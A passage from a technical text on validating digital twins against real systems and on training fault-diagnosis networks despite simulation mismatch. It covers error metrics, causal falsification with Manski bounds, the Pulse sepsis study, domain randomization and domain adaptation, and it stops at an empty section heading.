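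A calibrated twin should match the measurements that engineers used to calibrate it, so only other measurements can test it. If engineers calibrate at 900, 1,050 and 1,200 revolutions per minute, they would learn little about other speeds from more readings at those three. They would learn more by holding back whole conditions, such as every reading at 975 and 1,350.

Each held-out condition works as an independent test only once. If the twin fails at 1,350 and the engineers adjust it until it passes, that speed has become part of the calibration, and they need a new held-out condition for the next test.

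The twin and the pump must also receive the same inputs. ASIMOV's *Digital Twin Validation* (2024), a report from a European project that trains controllers on digital twins, calls this the "double validation problem". If the water in the test loop warms to 40 °C while the twin assumes 20 °C, any difference in vibration may come from the temperature mismatch, and a close match may be a coincidence.

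ASIMOV also warns against treating validity as yes-or-no. Its twins, like the pump's, supply training data, and it is hard to say how accurate that data must be when nobody fully understands how a network learns from it. One of the project's twins simulates an electron microscope. The simulated images never match the real ones exactly, so the engineers can check whether simpler features of the images follow the right trend. For the pump, engineers could check whether the bearing peak grows with speed at the right rate.

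### Comparing single values

The simplest comparison divides the difference between a prediction P and a measurement D by their combined uncertainty:

$$d = \frac{|P-D|}{\sqrt{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_D^2}}$$

Suppose the twin predicts a vibration of 3.0 millimetres per second at 1,350 revolutions per minute, with a standard uncertainty of 0.20, and the sensor reads 3.4, with an uncertainty of 0.15. The combined uncertainty is 0.25 and the difference is 0.4, so d is 1.6. Values up to about 2 are common when the twin is right, so this reading does not contradict the twin.

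A twin with a large uncertainty passes this test more easily than a precise one. Raising the twin's uncertainty to 1.0, for example, would lower d to 0.4 but make the prediction less useful. The engineers therefore also need a limit on the difference itself, in millimetres per second, that depends on the twin's purpose. For the diagnostic network, the limit from the earlier example is 0.5. The observed difference is 0.4, but with a sensor uncertainty of 0.15, the true difference could be 0.7. If 16 independent readings also averaged 3.4, the sensor uncertainty would fall to about 0.04, and the engineers could be fairly confident that the difference was below 0.5.

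For many measurements, engineers often report the root mean square error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(P_i-D_i)^2}$$

The RMSE has the same units as the measurements, but like the average gaps described earlier, it can hide large errors under one condition. If the twin is wrong by 0.1 in 95 tests and by 1.5 in the five tests with water above 60 °C, the RMSE is 0.35. That is below the limit of 0.5, although the error in the hot-water tests is three times the limit. The National Academies similarly note that many machine-learning methods for updating twins aim for good average performance and may make large errors on rare events.

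Mertens and Denil use both the average and the maximum relative error. The maximum would reveal the large errors in the hot-water tests, but a single faulty reading can also make it large. Relative error can also become enormous when the prediction is near zero, because the error is divided by the prediction. A 50-hertz motor current, for example, crosses zero 100 times a second. Mertens and Denil leave out the points near zero.

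They also recommend testing how a metric responds to errors of known size before relying on it. For example, deleting the fault component from a simulated current would show the weakness of correlation as a metric, described earlier.

Reporting the error separately for each condition is safer than a single summary, but it increases the risk of false alarms. If the engineers test a perfect twin in 20 conditions, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 64% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the engineers would test each condition at the 0.25% level. This makes real errors harder to detect, so they need more measurements in each condition.

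### Comparing whole distributions

A pump's vibration varies even when the settings stay the same, so the twin should reproduce the distribution of readings, not just their average. Suppose the real pump gives readings of 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4 because it switches between two flow patterns, while the twin gives 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5. Both sets have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, but the twin never produces either of the pump's usual readings.

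The Wasserstein distance detects this difference. For two sets of equal size, engineers sort each from lowest to highest, pair the values in order and average the absolute differences:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\right|$$

Every pair here differs by 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 millimetre per second. *Probabilistic Repair Logistics Modeling for Utility-Scale PV Inverter Fleets Using Event-Driven Simulation* (2026) uses this distance to compare repair times at solar plants, which fall into two groups: technicians scrap some units soon after checking them, while others go through several rounds of repair. A simulation could match the mean and variance of the repair times without reproducing either group. The Wasserstein distance accounts for differences across the whole range and is expressed in days, while the more familiar Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures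 only the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

These methods need many readings under the same conditions, but a pump in service may spend only an hour in a given state. Rhodes-Leader and Nelson (2023) developed a test for this situation. For each hour, engineers set the twin to the pump's recorded starting state, run it many times and calculate the fraction of simulated results at or below the real one. If 80 of 100 runs give a lower vibration than the pump, the fraction is 0.8. For a correct twin, the fractions from many hours spread evenly between 0 and 1, although conditions may differ every hour. Too many fractions near 1 mean the twin predicts too little vibration. If the fractions cluster near both 0 and 1, the twin's range of predictions is too narrow.

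Pooling the hours can still hide errors. Suppose the pump spends half its time at low speed, where the fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and half at high speed, where they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The pooled fractions look even from 0 to 1, although the twin predicts too much vibration at low speed and too little at high speed. The engineers should therefore repeat the test for each part of the operating range that matters.

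*Validation of Digital Twins* (Hua, Lazarova-Molnar and Francis, 2022) describes a much looser check, a proposal modelled on the Turing test in which a tester tries to tell the twin from the real system. The twin passes unless the tester can do so with a probability above 80%. A twin that the tester recognized 79% of the time would therefore pass, even though guessing would be right only half the time. A neural network could easily learn from differences that obvious.

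### Checking several outputs together

A twin can reproduce each signal correctly but combine the signals wrongly. Suppose a healthy pump alternates between two flows. At low flow it vibrates at 2 millimetres per second and draws 8 amperes, and at high flow it vibrates at 4 millimetres per second and draws 12 amperes. The twin swaps the currents, pairing the lower vibration with 12 amperes and the higher vibration with 8. Checking vibration and current separately would reveal no error. But if a real pump vibrates at 4 millimetres per second and draws 8 amperes when it cavitates, a network trained on the twin will learn to classify a cavitating pump as healthy.

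*Digital Twin Validation with Multi-Epoch, Multi-Variate Output Data* (He, Rhodes-Leader and Song) tests the outputs in two stages. It first applies Rhodes-Leader and Nelson's method to each output, then compares how the outputs vary together using a copula, which describes the dependence between variables separately from the distribution of each one. Every reading is converted to its rank among the simulated results, so periods with different conditions can be pooled.

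This pooling assumes that the outputs vary together in the same way in every period. That may hold for a healthy pump at ordinary flows, but cavitation can change the relationship between current and vibration. The engineers would need to test periods with cavitation separately, and they have few of them.

### Errors that cancel

In *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins*, Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026) show how a model with two wrong inputs can still produce the right output. In their simulated queue, an average of one customer arrives per minute and the server can handle two per minute. The model they tested had 1.5 arrivals per minute and a server that could handle 2.5. The long-run average time from arrival to departure is one divided by the service rate minus the arrival rate, so it is one minute in both cases.

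When they compared customers' mean waiting times in 40 runs, the test gave a p-value of 0.758. A correct model would show at least that much mismatch about three-quarters of the time, so the test detected no error. They then fed the model the actual arrival times and simulated only the service. The p-value fell below 0.001 because the simulated server was too fast. Using the actual service times with simulated arrivals revealed the error in the simulated arrivals just as clearly.

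Errors like these matter when conditions change. If arrivals increase by 50%, the average time in the real queue rises to two minutes, but the model predicts four. Ghasemloo and colleagues therefore warn against using such a model to evaluate other system designs.

In another experiment, they simulated three workstations in a row and doubled the middle one's average service time in the model. They then ran all 16 combinations of recorded and simulated inputs and correctly identified that station as the main source of the mismatch. But the "real" systems in both experiments were simulations, and the method assumes that the model's logic is right and only its inputs may be wrong. The pump's engineers can apply the idea by feeding the twin recorded water temperatures and supply voltages, but any remaining mismatch could come from the equations or the other inputs.

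### Accuracy for the decision

Small errors in each variable can still lead to a wrong decision. Suppose speed schedule A actually uses 100 kilowatt-hours a day and schedule B uses 103, but the twin predicts 102 for A and 101 for B. Both predictions are within 2%, yet an engineer who relies on them will choose B, which uses more energy. A twin that overestimated both by 20% would still rank them correctly.

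Mertens and Denil cite a definition under which a model is valid if it leads to decisions similar to those that experiments on the real system would support. *Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks* (2025) proposes a metric based on a similar idea. It compares how the twin and the real network move from one state to the next, and weights the differences by the value of the states, meaning the best result achievable from each. An error that leads to an equally good state therefore counts for little. Engineers usually have to estimate these values, and a mistake in the estimate can hide an important error in the twin.

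If the diagnostic network reports a fault when vibration exceeds 4 millimetres per second, a mismatch of 0.3 millimetres per second may change the result for a pump that vibrates at 3.9 but not for one that vibrates at 2.

### Operating records and confounding

Engineers often can't experiment on a machine in service, so Mertens and Denil treat a stretch of normal operation as the experiment. They run the same commands through the twin and compare the results. They tried this on a laboratory model of a dock crane, where each trip with a container is a natural stretch to compare. A pump runs continuously, so its engineers would have to divide the record into fixed periods or at events such as changes of speed.

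Comparing the twin with operating records tests its predictions only for the commands the operators chose. Engineers usually want to know what would happen after other commands, or after the same command in other circumstances, and they can draw wrong conclusions about both from the records.

Suppose a company has records of 2,000 episodes of cavitation in pumps like this one. In 70% of them the operator slowed the pump, and the cavitation stopped within ten minutes in 60% of those cases. In the other 30% the operator heard a rattle, suspected a damaged impeller and shut the pump down for repair. Nobody recorded the rattle. Suppose that slowing a rattling pump would have worked only 10% of the time. If operators slowed the pump in every episode, the success rate would be

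$$0.7\times 60\% + 0.3\times 10\% = 45\%.$$

The correct prediction is 45%, but the records show 60%, so a comparison with the records would favor a wrong twin that predicts 60% over an accurate one that appears 15 percentage points too low. The rattle causes this gap because it is an unmeasured confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the operator's action and the outcome.

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) give a similar example about cars in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. Drivers know roughly how old their pads are and avoid braking hard on old ones, but the data doesn't include the pads' age. Hard braking therefore looks safe in the data, and a twin that represents only cars with new pads appears accurate.

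Confounding can also distort a twin that engineers use to generate training data. If operators run pumps at 1,500 revolutions per minute only when they sound healthy, the records at that speed will come mostly from pumps in good condition. A twin that matches those records will predict too little vibration for an average pump at that speed.

### Why records alone cannot certify a twin

Cornish and colleagues start by defining what it means for a twin to be right about actions. Let X₀ be the state of the system before anyone acts, and let a be a sequence of actions. Let X(a) be the readings that would follow if someone carried out those actions, and let X̂(x₀, a) be the twin's prediction from starting state x₀. The twin is interventionally correct if

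$$\text{distribution of } \hat X(x_0,a) = \text{distribution of } X(a) \text{ given } X_0=x_0$$

for every sequence of actions and, apart from a set of starting states with zero probability, for every x₀. The twin doesn't have to predict each episode correctly. If slowing the pump really works 45% of the time from a given state, the twin should show it working in 45% of runs from that state.

They then restate a standard result from causal inference, the study of how to learn about causes from data. If people sometimes took a different action, the records alone can't determine what would have happened if everyone had taken this one. The proof works by changing only the outcomes that nobody saw. In the pump example, slowing the pump might have worked every time the operator shut it down instead, or none of those times. The records would be the same either way.

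A twin that predicts 60% could therefore be right or wrong, and collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't show which. Cornish and colleagues conclude that engineers can't use such records to certify a twin without further assumptions. The usual assumption is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that people chose their actions based only on recorded information and chance. The pump operators violated this assumption because they listened for a rattle that wasn't recorded.

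### Falsifying a twin

Although the records can't prove that a twin is right, they can sometimes prove that it is wrong. The method uses bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. In the pump example, slowing the pump succeeded in 60% of the 70% of episodes in which operators tried it, which is 42% of all episodes. The outcome of slowing the pump in the other 30% is unknown. If it would always have failed, the overall success rate is 42%. If it would always have worked, the rate is 72%:

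$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0 \;\le\; \text{true success rate} \;\le\; 0.7\times0.6+0.3\times1$$

A twin that predicts 80% must be wrong, whatever the operators knew. The records are consistent with a prediction of 50% but don't confirm it. With the 10% success rate assumed for rattling pumps, the correct figure is 45%, so the 50% prediction is 5 percentage points too high.

The width of the range equals the share of episodes in which operators did something other than slow the pump. If they had slowed it in only 10% of episodes, the range would be 90 percentage points wide and would rule out few possible values.

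The engineers must also allow for chance. Cornish and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent samples of any quantity with known limits. For a success rate tested at the 5% level, it adds this margin to the estimated bound:

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

Here n is the number of records, and a similar margin applies to the twin's average over its own runs. With 1,000 records and 1,000 runs, each margin is 4.3 percentage points. The upper bound rises from 72% to 76.3%, and the twin's prediction could be as low as 75.7%, so the ranges overlap and the test does not reject the twin. With 2,000 of each, the margins shrink to 3.0 points. The upper bound is then 75.0% and the twin's prediction is at least 77.0%, so the test rejects the twin.

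Long sequences of actions are harder to check because few cases follow any one sequence exactly. If 20% of patients receive a particular four-hour course of treatment, Manski's bounds span 80% of the range of possible values. Cornish and colleagues proved a version of the bounds that can be limited to cases whose readings follow a certain pattern. A case stays in this group if its readings fit the pattern for as long as its treatment followed the sequence. If 60% of the group received the full course, the bounds span only 40% of the range. They also proved that tightening these bounds requires further assumptions.

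### The Pulse sepsis study

Cornish and colleagues tested the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They used records from the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Each hour's action combined a dose of intravenous fluids with a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each dose had five levels, giving 25 possible treatments.

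The team set aside 583 patients to choose which comparisons to make and used the other 11,094 for testing. Each comparison concerned one physiological quantity, one sequence of treatments and one group of patients, defined by sex, age and whether the quantity was above or below its median at each hour. The team ran 26,115 simulations, each starting from a real patient's recorded state. It then tested whether Pulse's average was too low or too high in each of 721 comparisons, for a total of 1,442 hypotheses.

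The tests rejected 85 of these hypotheses, or 6% of the total. The rejections covered 10 physiological quantities according to the paper's text, but nine according to its detailed results. The team had corrected for the number of tests, so the chance of even one false rejection was at most 5%. Pulse's errors are therefore almost certainly real, although 5% tests without this correction could produce a similar number of rejections by chance.

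| Quantity | Rejected hypotheses | Hypotheses tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 | 94 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 | 94 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 | 94 |
| Skin temperature | 10 | 86 |
| Calcium in the blood | 5 | 88 |
| Glucose in the blood | 5 | 96 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in the arteries | 3 | 70 |
| Bicarbonate in the blood | 2 | 90 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 | 154 |

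Pulse consistently underpredicted chloride and skin temperature and overpredicted sodium and glucose. Because the errors are consistent, developers know what to correct and doctors know which outputs to distrust.

The version of Pulse in the study let users set a patient's starting heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, but it started the other quantities at default values. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concerned quantities that started at defaults. Some of the errors may therefore come from giving a patient with sepsis the wrong starting blood chemistry, which might be easier to fix than faulty physiology in the model.

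The tests rejected no hypotheses for heart rate or breathing rate, but this doesn't show that Pulse simulates them accurately, because the method is deliberately cautious. When the team replaced Hoeffding's inequality with bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty approximately by resampling the data, the number of rejections rose from 85 to 281. Manski's original bounds gave only 22 rejections among 690 hypotheses, so focusing on groups whose readings developed in similar ways made the tests more informative.

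Comparing Pulse directly with the records would have been misleading. For bicarbonate, the team plotted the simulated and recorded averages for two courses of treatment. The causal test rejected Pulse in the first hour for the course where the averages were closer, but did not reject it for the other course. Simulated and recorded glucose levels looked almost the same in two groups of patients, yet the test rejected Pulse in only one of them. The test result depends both on how closely the averages match and on how many patients received other treatments, because the number of those patients determines how much confounding is possible.

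### Randomized tests and complete records

Engineers can avoid confounding by choosing actions at random. Suppose the company tosses a coin in each of its next 400 episodes of cavitation and slows the pump in 200 of them. If slowing the pump works 90 times, the estimated success rate is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38 to 52%. That would rule out a twin that predicts 60%, which the 2,000 old records could not do. But operators must follow the coin toss even when they hear a rattle, and failing to slow a rattling pump could damage it. If they make exceptions for rattling pumps, the results will be confounded again.

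Cornish and colleagues point out that confounding is also impossible when the recorded history and the chosen action completely determine what happens next, because an operator's hidden reasons then can't affect the result. This may be a reasonable assumption for low-level physics, such as the current in a circuit with known voltage and resistance. It is less reasonable for a whole pump, because unrecorded factors can affect its vibration. Operators can also start logging what they notice, such as the rattle, but it is hard to be sure they have logged everything that matters.

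Randomized tests may not show how an action affects individual episodes. Suppose cavitation stops in 50% of episodes when operators slow the pump and in 50% when they don't. Slowing the pump may make no difference in any episode, or it may help in half of them and do harm in the other half. A twin can simulate the same episode both ways, but no test can directly check the pair of results, because only one of them can be observed. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, separates claims about the outcome of each action, which engineers can increasingly test, from claims about how one case would have turned out under both, which depend on assumptions. In medicine, *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) similarly treats accurate predictions of what happened as necessary but not sufficient to establish that predictions about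 the alternative treatment are valid.

A falsification can also go out of date, because Cornish and colleagues' method assumes that the system responds to actions the same way after testing as before. If the company fits impellers of a different design, slowing the pump might stop cavitation 80% of the time, and the twin that the old records falsified would be correct for the refitted pumps.

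## Training the network to cope with the remaining mismatch

Some mismatch will remain between the pump and its twin after calibration, and above 1,200 revolutions per minute the engineers don't know how much. They can still train the network so that the mismatch does less harm. Their choice of method depends mainly on how much real data they have and whether it is labelled.

### No real data: domain randomization

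Domain randomization means training on many versions of a simulation whose parameters vary at random. Engineers choose which parameters to vary, such as friction, sensor noise and delays, and set a range for each. Before each run, a program draws a new value from each range. It then simulates the pump in one of its four health states and saves the readings with the correct label. To score well across thousands of runs, the network must use patterns that hold in most versions.

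In the earlier damping example, a network trained on the uncalibrated twin set its limit at 4 millimetres per second and missed a real fault at 3.5. Suppose the engineers instead vary the simulated damping between one and two times the original value. Simulated faulty pumps then vibrate at 3 to 6, while healthy ones stay near 2. The network learns a limit of about 2.5 and catches the real fault, even though the engineers knew only a range that contained the real damping.

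Aljalbout and colleagues name drone navigation as one of the earliest uses of randomization. Researchers later used it for the walking robots and racing drones mentioned earlier, and for robot hands that manipulate objects. The survey also cites the walking and racing studies as examples of successful calibration, so those robots benefited from both methods. It describes a variant of randomization in which a program starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the controller succeeds.

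Ranges that are too wide make the training task harder than the real one. Suppose engineers don't know how much a healthy pump vibrates, so they vary the simulated level evenly between 1 and 5, although the real level is always near 2. The level for faulty pumps varies evenly between 3 and 6. A reading of 3.5 fits both states. With equal numbers of healthy and faulty runs, the probability of a fault at that reading is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4), or 57%. Operators who act only on alarms with at least 90% confidence will ignore a fault that a narrower healthy range would have made obvious.

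Wider ranges in the simulator make the controller more cautious. Suppose the real pump starts to cavitate at 1,500 revolutions per minute, and the simulated versions start anywhere between 1,300 and 1,700. A controller that must avoid cavitation in every version has to stay below 1,300, which gives up about 13% of the flow. With a range of 1,450 to 1,550, it would give up about 3%.

Giving the network more data about the individual machine reduces this drawback. If the network also receives a recording of the same pump when healthy, it can compare 3.5 with that pump's usual 2 and recognize the fault. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a similar method for robots, called rapid motor adaptation. In simulation, where the true parameter values are available, an additional network learns to infer how the robot's surroundings behave, and the controller adjusts its commands accordingly.

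Varying the parameters can't add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Ten thousand versions of the pump's twin with different friction and damping all lack the resonance in the pipework, and a network trained on them may mistake the amplified harmonic for a bearing fault. The engineers could add a resonance with a random frequency and strength, but only if they suspect that one exists. The simulated runs in *FactoryNet* used domain randomization, and detectors trained on them still found no faults on the real arms.

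Aljalbout and colleagues cite a method that chooses the ranges from recorded real data and can compensate for effects the simulator leaves out. This compensation is similar to using a calibrated parameter to make up for an error in the equations. It can help in the recorded conditions, but there is little reason to trust it outside them.

### A few measurements: training on plausible twins

Even a few measurements are a better basis for the ranges than guesswork. Bayesian calibration gives a probability for each possible twin, and engineers can train one network on many twins in proportion to those probabilities:

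$$\min_w \sum_k p(\theta_k\mid z)\,L(w,\theta_k)$$

Here w is the network's weights, and L is its average loss (the error that training reduces) on data from a twin with parameters θₖ. With the probabilities calculated from one vibration reading in the calibration example, about 4,500 of 10,000 simulated runs would use the middle damping value and about 2,700 would use each of the other two.

In an experiment by Ruah and colleagues, four devices shared a radio channel to one base station. A packet is less likely to arrive if several devices transmit in the same time slot, but nobody knows in advance by how much. The devices used reinforcement learning in a twin of the channel to learn when to transmit. The researchers trained them either on only the most probable twin or on many twins with different levels of interference, drawn according to their probabilities. Training on many twins gave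 better results on the target channel, especially when calibration data was scarce.

Suppose two devices each have a packet to send in every time slot. If they take turns, one packet arrives per slot. If both transmit, each packet arrives with probability q. The data leave three possible digital twins, in which q is 0.6 (40% probability), 0.4 (30%) or 0.2 (30%). In the most probable twin, transmitting together delivers an average of 1.2 packets per slot and looks better than taking turns. Averaged over all three twins, it delivers only 0.84, so taking turns is the better choice.

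The "real" channel in the experiment was also a simulation, so the result is no evidence that the method copes with physics missing from every twin. More measurements can make that problem worse. In the earlier example, where the twin's equation omitted seal friction, the plausible values of the parameter *a* cluster around the best fit, 1.26, as data accumulate at the same speeds. The network then trains on nearly identical twins, all of which overestimate the friction at high speed.

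Ruah and colleagues also note that sampling many twins and training on them takes extra computing, and that the method needs a sensible prior. But engineers can use the same collection of twins for several purposes. The pump's engineers, for example, could use it to train both the diagnostic network and a speed controller.

### Unlabelled real data: matching the features

Most plants have far more recordings than diagnoses. Domain adaptation uses the undiagnosed recordings, together with labelled simulated data, to train a network for the real machine. Usually, one part of the network turns a signal into a list of numbers, called features, and a second part turns the features into a diagnosis. The network learns to diagnose simulated faults while keeping the overall distribution of features similar for simulated and real signals. Engineers hope that what the second part learns from simulated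 features will then work on real ones.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different the two groups are:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(s,s')}+\overline{k(r,r')}-2\,\overline{k(s,r)}$$

Here s and s′ are simulated features, r and r′ are real ones, and the bars denote averages over all pairs. The function k measures similarity, which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose the simulated features are 0 and 1, the real ones are 1 and 2, and k is exp(−(difference)²/2). The average similarity is 0.803 within each group and 0.587 between them, so MMD² is 0.432. Moving both real features down by 1 would reduce it to zero. Training minimizes the diagnostic loss on simulated data plus a multiple of the discrepancy.

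Adversarial adaptation replaces this formula with an extra classifier, called a discriminator, which learns to tell simulated features from real ones:

$$\min_{g,h}\,\max_{d}\;\big[L_{\text{diagnosis}}(g,h)-\lambda L_{\text{discriminator}}(g,d)\big]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator d to reduce its own loss, and the feature extractor g to increase that loss while helping the diagnostic part h stay accurate. The weight λ sets how strongly training favors matching the features. If even a good discriminator can tell the two groups of features apart no better than chance, the groups match.

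Wang, Michau and Fink (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning for Fault Diagnosis*, compared maximum mean discrepancy with a discriminator on a public set of bearing recordings. The bearings were either healthy or had one of nine faults (three locations, each with three sizes). Each test used labelled recordings at one motor load and unlabelled recordings at another. Average accuracy over the 12 tests rose from 95.0% without adaptation to 99.4% with maximum mean discrepancy and 99.1% with the discriminator. The discrepancy method took about three times as long to train as the unadapted network, and the computation it needs can grow with the square of the number of samples.

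These are strong results for a change of load. But both groups of recordings were real and came from the same equipment, so they probably differed much less than a twin differs from a machine. The unlabelled recordings also covered all ten health states, whereas a well-run pump would supply almost only recordings of healthy operation.

### A bound on the real error

A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues explains why matching features can work. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, use it as their starting point. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it is

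$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda^*.$$

- ε_T(h) is the error rate of classifier h on real data, known as the target.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate on simulated data, known as the source. Engineers can measure it directly.
- d measures how different the two groups of data look to classifiers of the type in use, which form the set H. Take any two of these classifiers and count how often they disagree on simulated data and on real data. Half of d is the largest possible difference between those two rates. Estimating it requires no labels.
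- λ* is the smallest total of simulated and real error that any single classifier in H can achieve. Nobody can calculate it without labelled real data.

If the simulated error is 2%, half of d is 5% and λ* is 3%, the real error is at most 10%. If λ* were 60%, the limit would be 67%, which is too high to be useful.

Domain adaptation lowers the simulated error and d, but changing the features can also raise λ*. In an example adapted from Zhao and colleagues, a feature lies between −1 and 0 for simulated pumps, and values above −0.5 indicate a fault. For real pumps, it lies between 1 and 2, and values below 1.5 indicate a fault. The simple rule "fault between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every pump in both groups correctly, so λ* is zero.

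Now the network aligns the groups by adding 1 to each simulated value and subtracting 1 from each real one. Both groups then spread evenly from 0 to 1 and match perfectly, but the simulated faults occupy the upper half of that range and the real faults the lower half. Any label a classifier assigns to a given value is therefore wrong for one of the groups. Its error rates on the two groups add up to 100%, so a network that makes no mistakes in simulation will misdiagnose every real pump.

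Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they trained networks to recognize handwritten and photographed digits. Accuracy on the target images rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the training images kept rising. Engineers without labelled real data can't see that fall, so they won't know when to stop training.

### When faults are rarer in reality

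Simulated training sets usually contain far more faults than real records do. Suppose half of the simulated examples are faults but only 2% of the real ones are, and the features match perfectly. The network then reports faults at the same rate, q, in both groups. Its simulated error is at least the difference between q and 50%, and its real error is at least the difference between q and 2%. Together,

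$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;|0.50-q|+|q-0.02|\;\ge\;0.48.$$

The error rates on simulated and real data must add up to at least 48%, whatever the network's design. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* for the case where the simulated error is zero, so the real error is at least 48%. If 200 of 10,000 real windows contain faults, such a network reports 5,000. At least 4,800 of those are false alarms, whereas a program that always reported "healthy" would make 200 mistakes.

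Fairness researchers found a closely related limit for classifiers that must treat two groups of people alike. According to *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), the error for at least one group must be at least half the difference between the groups' base rates, which would be 24% here. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls matching features while minimizing simulated error "fundamentally flawed" when the proportions differ.

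The obvious remedy is to reweight the simulated data to match the real proportions of faults and healthy runs. In this example, each simulated fault would get a weight of 0.04 and each healthy run a weight of 1.96. *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes a way to estimate the real proportions from unlabelled data, assuming each class looks the same in simulated and real data. As a simple version, suppose a network flags 98% of simulated faults, 3% of simulated healthy windows and 5% of real windows. The share of faults in the real data, s, then satisfies 0.98s + 0.03(1 − s) = 0.05, which gives about 2.1%.

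That assumption may not hold for a digital twin. If model error makes the network flag 5% of real healthy windows instead of 3%, the same calculation still gives a fault share of 2.1%, even if there are no faults. The engineers would do better to take the share from maintenance records. Even with the right share, healthy readings make up 98% of both groups, so the few faults can be mismatched without changing the discrepancy much.

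Wu and colleagues relax the matching instead. They allow real features to be more common than simulated ones in any region, up to a chosen ratio, as long as the simulated features cover all the regions where real ones occur. For the pump, a ratio of 1.96 is enough to permit a perfect classifier. In their experiments, relaxed matching worked better than exact matching when the proportions differed and about as well when they didn't. But they acknowledge that a network can meet the relaxed condition and still pair real faults with simulated healthy pumps, and they knew of no adversarial method that guaranteed the right pairing.

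### When the real data contain no faults

In two years of recordings from a healthy pump, some health states are missing altogether, which is an extreme case of different proportions. In *Missing-Class-Robust Domain Adaptation by Unilateral Alignment for Fault Diagnosis*, Wang, Michau and Fink (2020) measured the effect of missing classes, using plain handwritten digits as the labelled data and digits on coloured backgrounds as the unlabelled data. They removed some digits from the unlabelled images but tested the network on all ten digits.

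| Digits present in the unlabelled data | No adaptation | Adversarial adaptation | One-sided adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.5% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 72.8% | 74.7% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 54.7% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 27.0% | 73.0% |

When the unlabelled data contained only one of the ten digits, ordinary adversarial adaptation was less than half as accurate as no adaptation. The network had to match the features of ten digits with the features of one, which disrupted the differences it had learned between the digits. The team's one-sided method first trains a network on the labelled data alone and saves its features. It then penalizes any later change in the labelled features, so that most of the change occurs in the unlabelled ones.

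The same researchers repeated the test on the public bearing recordings. The unlabelled data contained only healthy bearings and one small fault, so eight of the ten states were missing. With all the states present, adversarial adaptation had scored 99.1%. Here it scored 95.3%, barely above the unadapted network's 95.0%, while one-sided adaptation scored 96.6%. For the pump, it is therefore better to avoid ordinary matching on healthy recordings and to expect only a modest gain from the one-sided version.

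Matching can also remove information that the diagnosis needs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* that forcing features to be the same across operating conditions may distort the ones that reveal faults. The pump's bearing peak moves with speed, so a network that discards all information about speed can't locate it. Liu and colleagues introduce the adversarial loss gradually and leave some information about the operating condition in the features. Matching features also doesn't make up for missing physics, and it did not help the fault detectors in *FactoryNet*.

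### Labelled real data: fine-tuning and mixing

Labels on real data let engineers match each simulated fault with the same real fault, which methods without labels can't guarantee. In fine-tuning, engineers train a network on simulated data, then continue training it on labelled real data. They usually change the weights in smaller steps during the second stage, so that a few real examples don't erase what the network learned in simulation.

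If the pump's engineers fine-tune the network on only six recordings of bearing faults, all made at 1,200 revolutions per minute, it may come to rely only on the peak at 60.7 hertz to detect a fault. It may then perform worse at 1,500 revolutions per minute than it did before fine-tuning. Including simulated faults at other speeds in the fine-tuning data would reduce that risk.

Xia and colleagues designed their motor network to adapt from very few examples. They first trained it on twin data through many small practice tasks, so that it learned to diagnose faults from a few recordings of each health state. For the real motor, they calculated an average feature, called a prototype, for each state. They generated variations of the few real examples to make these averages more reliable, and trained the network to keep the real and simulated prototypes of each state close together. This full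 method clearly beat the baseline at 1,200 revolutions. It requires a real example of every health state and a twin that can simulate them all.

Engineers can also mix real and simulated data in one training set. In *SynthSoM-Twin*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a twin of two road scenes in Tempe, Arizona, to train networks that predict the strength of radio signals and the best direction for a transmitter's beam. Training on the twin's data plus less than 15% of the real data gave results similar to or better than training on all the real data alone. The team concludes that a good twin can save over 85% of the measurement cost. But they used real camera and laser recordings of the same streets to place each vehicle and pedestrian in the twin, and their estimate of the savings doesn't appear to account for the cost of those recordings.

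Mixing real and simulated data is less reliable when the twin's errors are large. In a beam-selection test that Ruah and colleagues describe, a network trained on both had no clear advantage over one trained on the real data alone. When simulated examples greatly outnumber real ones, the network mostly learns the simulator's errors. Engineers can give the real examples more weight, but they have to choose that weight, preferably by testing on other real data.

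### Correcting the training loss

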